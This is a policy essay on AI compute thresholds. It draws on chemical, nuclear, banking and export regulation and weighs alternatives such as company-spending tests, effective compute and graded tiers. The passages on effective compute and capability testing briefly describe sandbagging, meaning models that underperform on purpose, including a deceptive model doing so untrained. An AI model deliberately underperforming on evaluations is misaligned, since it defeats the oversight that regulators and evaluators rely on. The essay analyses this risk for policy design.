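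The Seveso directive adds up the stocks of hazardous chemicals on a site because, for example, two tanks of chlorine can leak together. Training compute doesn't add up in the same way across models. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each do not together have the abilities of one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This suggests that a regulator should add up the computation that contributed to a single model, as the EU does, rather than the total for all of a company's models.

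For some hazards, regulators can calculate harm from a quantity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a chemical spill is closely tied to harm, while AI risks may depend more on capabilities or fields of knowledge. It adds that other regulators have dealt with complicated chains of harm. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely the patient is to be harmed and how many patients are exposed. Clinical trials provide evidence for these estimates, but no regulator could run a trial in which people use a model to build and release a biological weapon.

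Even with a good estimate of harm, regulators must still decide how much harm to accept. Koessler and colleagues studied how regulators do this in aviation, nuclear power, shipping, spaceflight and other industries, and found that most seem to have copied a figure from another industry or country. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which the limits range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. Differences in what the rules cover may explain some of that gap.

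Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits indirectly for AI. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and work out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The US Department of Energy worked backwards from a radiation dose in much the same way, but for AI the result would be a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to inform that threshold but not to determine it, because there are few past incidents to learn from and companies have an incentive to produce low estimates.

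### Learning from accidents

An accident can help regulators correct a threshold only if investigators know how much of the regulated quantity was involved. After the Toulouse explosion, officials could establish that the plant had already been fully subject to Seveso II. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody can check that explanation without knowing how much compute was used to train the models involved.

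*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system for reporting AI incidents. The definition of an incident would start narrow, and regulators would revise it as reports came in. California has amended its data-breach law several times to cover new threats. The report also warns that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Incident reports may therefore be a poor guide to how often models below a threshold cause harm.

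Training compute is also harder to inspect than a chlorine tank, because the training run is over by the time an inspector arrives. The model's weights show roughly how many parameters it has, but not how much text its developer used to train it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some compare chips with uranium because governments might control AI through its physical inputs. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz discusses, warn that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Baker (2023) is more hopeful, and argues that if governments concentrated on chips and developed methods in advance, they could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have already handled. His argument supports monitoring chips more strongly than it supports compute thresholds, because an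 inspector who has found every chip still has to learn which models those chips trained.

### Copies and connections

Chemical laws apply to whoever holds the substance, whereas compute laws mainly apply to whoever trained the model. That leaves a gap, because copying a model takes no training compute. Anyone who has downloaded Llama 3 405B, for example, has a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company with 30 tonnes of chlorine can also leave Seveso's upper tier by selling 10 tonnes, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't take them back.

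A leak from a plant also has a limited reach. When American nuclear regulators set their safety goals, they considered individuals within 1 mile of a power plant and the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think limits for AI may need to cover the whole world, since a cyberattack can reach any connected system. A compute threshold therefore doesn't need to depend on who lives near the data centre, whereas having people live nearby was a problem at the fertiliser store in West, Texas.

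Banks are a closer comparison in this respect, because one bank's failure can bring down others. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that research on systemic risk in finance studies how institutions affect one another, while the AI Act concentrates on the capabilities of individual models. They describe four ways in which AI failures could become systemic:

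- Many businesses rely on the same model, so one fault affects them all.
- Several models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs.
- A model built into a large platform spreads harmful material or creates feedback loops.
- A public institution builds a model's errors into its decisions, as when police use biased predictions to decide where to patrol.

Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In their view, a small model used throughout critical infrastructure may be more dangerous than a large one that few people use.

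Training compute is a poor guide to how widely people depend on a model. The number of users might be a better one once a model is on the market. Banking law also relies on an imperfect proxy, despite the research behind it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* (2026) argues that asset size is only a rough proxy for a bank's complexity and connections, and cites three American banks that failed in 2023. It also objects to sudden jumps in cost. Once a bank passes $10 billion in assets, even by 1 per cent, it comes under an extra supervisor and a cap on its debit-card fees.

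Training compute has also grown faster than the quantities used in older thresholds. The American limit on computer exports to tier 3 countries rose 27-fold in just over six years. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, training compute would grow that much in less than two and a half years.

### Is it the wrong comparison?

A critic could object that training compute is not comparable to tonnage, because tonnage measures how much of a dangerous substance a site holds, whereas training compute measures the work that went into making a model. The chemical equivalent would be a law that judged factories by their electricity use, which would miss an efficient factory making nerve gas and catch a wasteful one making bleach.

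The older quantities also have advantages that compute lacks. Chlorine's properties don't change, banks publish audited accounts, and an official can examine a computer before it is exported. A threshold of 10^26 operations has none of these advantages, so it may look like a safety limit without the same knowledge to support it.

Regulators in other fields have faced most of these difficulties separately. The danger of ammonium nitrate varies with its grade, so legislators split its entry by grade. American officials replaced the metric for computers when it misjudged them, and Congress moved the threshold for banks largely for political reasons. But these examples show only that flawed thresholds can last, since Silicon Valley Bank failed below the new bank threshold and the computer limits never dealt with clusters. Regulators also can't sort training operations by danger the way a laboratory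 can sort ammonium nitrate by grade, because nobody can tell before training which operations will produce a dangerous ability.

Compute thresholds have the modest purpose of deciding which models to examine, and Heim and Koessler compare them with other rules that select what to examine. For example, the EPA's ecological risk assessments first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and study the site more thoroughly only if it does. European data-protection law requires an impact assessment when an organisation processes personal data "on a large scale", and member states have chosen different numbers to define that. Similarly, electricity use might be a tolerable way to choose which factories to inspect first, even though it would be a poor reason to close one.

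Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter such as a compute threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that there is little harm in using compute or cost to decide who must register a model with the government, but that laws restricting how models may be released need careful cost-benefit analysis first. Both accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, so their arguments support a threshold for notification or testing much better than a ceiling on compute.

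Hatz finds that historical comparisons can supply useful concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even when the technologies differ. She argues that finding a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This is true, but it makes the method hard to fault, since both similarities and differences count in its favour. Her review included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so the writers had presumably already found the comparison useful.

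### The lesson that fails

The Department of Energy's method of calculating a threshold from an accident does not carry over to compute. Even if a legislature knew how much compute a dangerous ability takes today, it could not tell how much the same ability will take in two years, because estimates of how fast training methods improve differ too widely. It would also lack reliable figures for the likelihood of misuse and the number of deaths.

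Working backwards from harm may still help regulators choose which capabilities to test for, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, but regulators cannot yet use it to set a compute threshold.

### The lessons that survive

Other industries' experience is more useful for deciding what a law needs besides the number. A legislature should first state its aim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a metric that matches the law's purpose, and gives examples from other fields. To spare small employers paperwork, OSHA uses a measure of the company, partly exempting businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping certain injury records. To protect children from lead, American law uses a measure of the product, limiting lead to 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products, which laboratories test.

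The report advises against relying on ordinary measures of company size, such as revenue, for AI, because a small company can build a very influential model. It also advises against using training compute alone. California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue.

Stating the aim also helps regulators revise the threshold later. EPA and OSHA could defend different threshold quantities for the same chemical because EPA was protecting neighbours and OSHA was protecting workers. Similarly, a regulator that knows whether its law is meant to track the frontier or catch a fixed capability can tell whether new evidence is a reason to raise or lower the threshold.

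Legislators should also plan for revision from the start. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft of the California report, wrote that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete" and that easy updating should be a core part of the design. The final report adds that regulators should be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold's value. The history of computer export controls supports this, since officials kept raising the MTOPS limit for ten years before they replaced the formula.

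Finally, a law needs a way to handle dangerous cases below the threshold. American chemical law imposes a general duty to prevent accidents regardless of quantity, and the AI Act lets the Commission designate individual models. The California report cites that power and the EU's scientific panel as ways to catch models that a fixed threshold misses, but SB 53 includes neither.

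## What would a threshold that can adjust look like?

A legislature that expects its compute threshold to go out of date can schedule reviews, let an agency change the number, or write a formula that changes it automatically. It can also base the threshold on something that may go out of date more slowly, such as company size.

Four hypothetical models help compare these designs. Three large companies train one model each, and each company spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. A small company that spends $30 million a year trains the fourth model, which is distilled.

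| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulky | Large company | 3 × 10^26 | Well behind the leaders |
| Lean | Large company | 8 × 10^25 | Among the best in the world |
| Distilled | Small company | 4 × 10^24 | Average in most subjects, close to the leaders at hacking |
| In-house | Large company | 1.2 × 10^27, kept secret | Among the best in the world, never released |

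Any law aimed at the most capable models should cover the lean and in-house models. The bulky model needs a quick check at most. A law aimed at a fixed level of capability should also cover the distilled model, while a law that tracks the frontier can leave it out. California's current threshold of 10^26 covers the bulky and in-house models but misses the lean and distilled ones.

### Leaving the decision until later

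California relies on a scheduled review, as the first Seveso directive did for its tonnages. The state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on SB 53's definitions. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing, gives no end date for this duty. The schedule ensures that someone reconsiders the threshold, but the legislature can ignore the advice, and the law will not cover the lean model until the legislature acts.

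Proposals to change the rules may also come before a scheduled report. The Governor of California published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI rules in November 2026, six weeks before the department's first report was due. The state's Government Operations Agency drafted them with advice from four outside experts, and the governor's announcement does not mention a compute threshold.

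Under a stronger design, an agency changes the number itself, as American officials did with their limits on computer exports. Under SB 1047, for example, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by 2027 and every year after, and a board would have had to approve each change, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. If the agency had set the threshold at 5 × 10^25, the law would have covered the lean model.

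An agency can act faster than a legislature, though perhaps not fast enough. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change, but a European delegated act normally takes three months to come into force after the Commission adopts it. An agency may also not use its power, or may rely too heavily on what the industry tells it, as happened with computer exports.

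American courts limit how much Congress can leave to a federal agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two recent changes. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the newer major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance.

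If Congress told an agency to regulate "frontier models" without defining the term, a developer could ask a court to reject the agency's definition. A statute that sets a number, states its purpose and expressly lets the agency replace it would be much safer from such a challenge. Congress could also limit the power, for example by allowing any threshold between 10^25 and 10^27. That might reassure people who fear what a later official would do, but the agency could then never lower the threshold enough to cover the distilled model. The two doctrines concern federal agencies, so they would not stop California from giving a state department this power, though political opposition prevented it in 2025.

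### A number that follows the largest models

A formula can adjust the threshold automatically. Heim and Koessler describe two versions, one that sets the threshold at the training compute of the largest model at any given time and one that sets it at a tenth of that. American merger law similarly ties its threshold to the size of the economy. A closer precedent is the abandoned export rule of January 2025, which exempted any closed model less capable than the best public one.

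Suppose the law covers every model above a tenth of the largest known run. The bulky model is the largest the regulator knows about, so the cutoff is 3 × 10^25 and the law covers the lean model. When the regulator learns of the in-house model, the cutoff rises to 1.2 × 10^26, and the lean model's developer no longer has any duties under the law, although its model is as capable as before.

Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle. Developers treat their compute totals as commercially sensitive, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or much more. A regulator could require developers to report their totals in confidence, but if it published the cutoff, anyone could multiply it by ten to find the largest total. Rounding the cutoff would hide the exact total but make the cutoff somewhat less accurate.

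Hardware records might help to check the reports. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that compute-based definitions have a direct technical link to computing hardware, so a legislature could align them with rules on computing infrastructure. A regulator that knew of every large data centre could at least calculate the maximum size of a secret run.

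A law could instead cover a fixed number of models, such as the five trained with the most compute. The regulator would have the same number of models to examine each year. But a developer's duties could end because a rival had trained a model with more compute, and a wasteful model could take the place of a better one. A law covering only the top two of the invented models would include the in-house and bulky models but miss the lean one.

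A formula also can't take account of new knowledge. If researchers found that models of a certain size were harmless, or much more dangerous than expected, the formula would still produce the same cutoff. Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators override it.

### Correcting for better training methods

Effective compute is an attempt to measure training compute and algorithmic efficiency together. It is the amount of compute that a model would have needed to reach its performance with older methods:

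E = C × m

C is the model's actual training compute, and m is how many times as much compute the older methods would have needed for the same performance. If matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have taken 10^26 FLOP with GPT-4's methods, m is 10.

Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against GPT-4's methods. The bulky model's developer still uses those methods, so m is 1 and the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If m is 50 for the lean model, its effective compute is 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the law covers it. The in-house model is far above the threshold at the same rate of efficiency. Of the automatic designs, only this one ranks the lean model above the bulky one.

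Whether the law covers the distilled model depends on the choice of test. If m is 50 on a test of general knowledge, the model's effective compute is 2 × 10^26, well below the threshold. If m is 300 on a test of hacking, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10^27, which is above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which measure of performance to use or when to take it. Loss changes smoothly but is a weak indicator of practical ability, while scores on practical tests can jump suddenly and depend on how the tester words the questions. A developer could also make its model underperform on the chosen test. Outsiders would have trouble checking the result without learning about the developer's methods.

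The nearest precedent is the formula American officials adopted for computer exports in 2006, which weighted processors by type. An engineer could apply that formula to a computer's design before anyone built the machine, but nobody can calculate m reliably from a training plan, because m depends on how the finished model performs.

Heim and Koessler think effective compute could one day serve as the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but in 2024 they recommended against using it in regulation. They thought it was better suited to use inside companies, some of which were already using it to decide when to run safety tests. It is also somewhat circular as a legal measure, because a regulator that trusts a test enough to calculate m from it could set a threshold for the test score and leave compute out.

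### Four things a law could measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of making a model, the model itself and its impact. It treats training compute as a measure of cost.

| Basis | Example | When the developer knows the result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small companies with influential models, and catches large firms that are only trying AI out |
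| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Ignores how widely people use the model, and needs frequent updates |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know the number |

The report also examines whether outsiders can check each quantity. They can often repeat a capability test, but they need access to computing records to check training compute. They may have no way to check the amount of training data. An earlier New York law on AI let companies decide whether it covered them. When a company published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it was exempt or breaking the law.

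The report describes risk tests and impact measures as promising for safety law because they are closer to what the law is meant to address, but says both need more development. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the number of users with compute to catch the most widely used models. If the distilled model became popular, a user threshold would cover it where a compute threshold would not, but only after many people were already using it.

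### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, offers the most developed alternative to a compute threshold. It proposes applying the law to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI, and they expect this group to change more slowly than its models do, so the threshold would need fewer updates.

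Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their precedent because they think AI is much more like banking than like drug development. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so the law supervises the bank as a whole. Drug regulators mostly approve individual products, which suits an industry where development is slow and a finished pill does not change.

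They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a capable AI agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. A law that regulates individual models above a threshold might not address any of these dangers.

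Regulating the company also avoids some difficult questions about how to count models. Suppose a company uses a covered model to invent a more efficient training method, then uses that method to train a stronger model below the threshold. Under a compute threshold, someone has to decide whether the new model inherits its predecessor's status, but under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test the company has duties either way. It also isn't necessary to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using.

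The spending test would cover the developers of the bulky, lean and in-house models but miss the developer of the distilled model. It is especially useful for the in-house model, because a regulator that has never heard of the model can still see that the company spends billions on AI.

A test of AI spending would spare established companies that are only trying AI out, which answers one of the California report's objections to measuring company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it would still miss small companies with influential models. If dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan would still want special rules for the largest companies, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in defences, and warn that strict limits on who may possess a model could threaten personal liberty.

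A company could try to avoid the test by splitting its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The definition of the research may be easier to exploit. Their sample wording covers work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is broad ability comparable to human thinking, and a company could claim that its aim was narrower.

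Company size can also mean something other than revenue or research spending. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six measures:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI as a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
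- training compute above 10^26 operations, or another figure set by a commission
- more than 500 employees working on AI

It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. Counting money raised would help capture well-funded start-ups that have no revenue yet, which SB 53 puts in its lower tier. But every extra measure adds a definition that people can dispute.

### Filtering first, testing afterwards

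Heim and Koessler's design uses compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards those models need. The US Department of Energy similarly compares a nuclear facility's stocks with standard quantities before it allows a fuller analysis. If the filter were set at 10^25, the developer of the bulky model would have to test it and could then ask the regulator to exempt it. The lean and in-house models would remain covered. The filter would miss the distilled model, but a regulator with powers like the European Commission's could designate it after learning what it can do.

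This design depends on how reliable the tests are. Heim and Koessler warn that testers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better-worded request might bring it out. Slight changes in wording can alter results considerably, and researchers use several competing tests for the same skill. A company may choose the tests that suit it or train its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might sandbag without being trained to.

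Capability tests are even weaker when they determine whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer would have a reason not to investigate its models, since finding a dangerous ability would bring new duties. If compute or company size triggers the duty to test, a developer can't avoid the law by not testing. It could still test carelessly, so the regulator would need to set the tests or have someone other than the developer run them.

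The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, would give capabilities a larger role. It worries that legal definitions of frontier models will increasingly diverge. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. A shared definition would spare developers some confusion, but they could not tell before training whether a model would meet it.

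### Graded duties

A law can also have several thresholds, with heavier duties at each, as the Seveso directive does. Suppose a developer must register any model above 10^24 FLOP, test any model above 10^25 and give outside evaluators access to any model above 10^26. The distilled model's developer would have to register it, so the regulator would at least know that it exists. The 10^24 threshold would also cover many harmless models, so registration would have to take very little time and money.

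Because these tiers depend on compute alone, outside evaluators would assess the bulky model but not the lean one, which is much more capable. This mistake would matter less than under a single threshold of 10^26, because the lean model's developer would still have to test it, and the regulator could move it up a tier if the results justified that. If the law did not allow the regulator to do this, compute alone would determine which developers were supervised most strictly.

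The table compares the main designs. It assumes that developers report honestly and that the law applies to models they never release.

| Design | Bulky | Lean | Distilled | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 with a yearly review | Covered | Missed until the legislature acts | Missed | Covered |
| Agency lowers the number to 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
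| The same, once the in-house run is known | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| The two models with the most training compute | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Effective compute above 10^27 | Missed | Covered | Depends on the test | Covered |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Filter at 10^25, then tests and designation | Tested, then let out | Covered | Covered only if designated | Covered |
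| Three compute tiers | Outside evaluation | Developer's own tests | Registration | Outside evaluation |

If the law's duties began only at release, every design based on individual models would miss the in-house one.

### Knowing the duties in advance

A company planning a training run can't predict how large its rivals' largest runs will be or how its own model will perform on tests, so it can't know in advance whether a threshold based on either will cover its model. Designs that identify capable models more accurately therefore tend to give developers less warning.

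A legislature can reduce this conflict by basing each duty on facts that are available when the duty begins. Planned compute or spending can trigger requirements for notification and protection against theft, and test results can determine what the developer must do before release. American air-pollution law already uses a forward-looking trigger. The California report notes that a chemical plant needs a permit if it has the potential to emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, even if it emits less.

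A regulator could also make a relative threshold more predictable by publishing one cutoff each January, based on runs completed the year before, and keeping it for twelve months. The cutoff would always be somewhat out of date, but developers could plan around it.

Lowering a threshold can bring a training run under regulation partway through. The law could let each run keep the threshold that applied when it began, but companies would then have a reason to start runs early or to describe later training as part of an old run. Limiting that protection to, say, six months would reduce what they gain from doing either.
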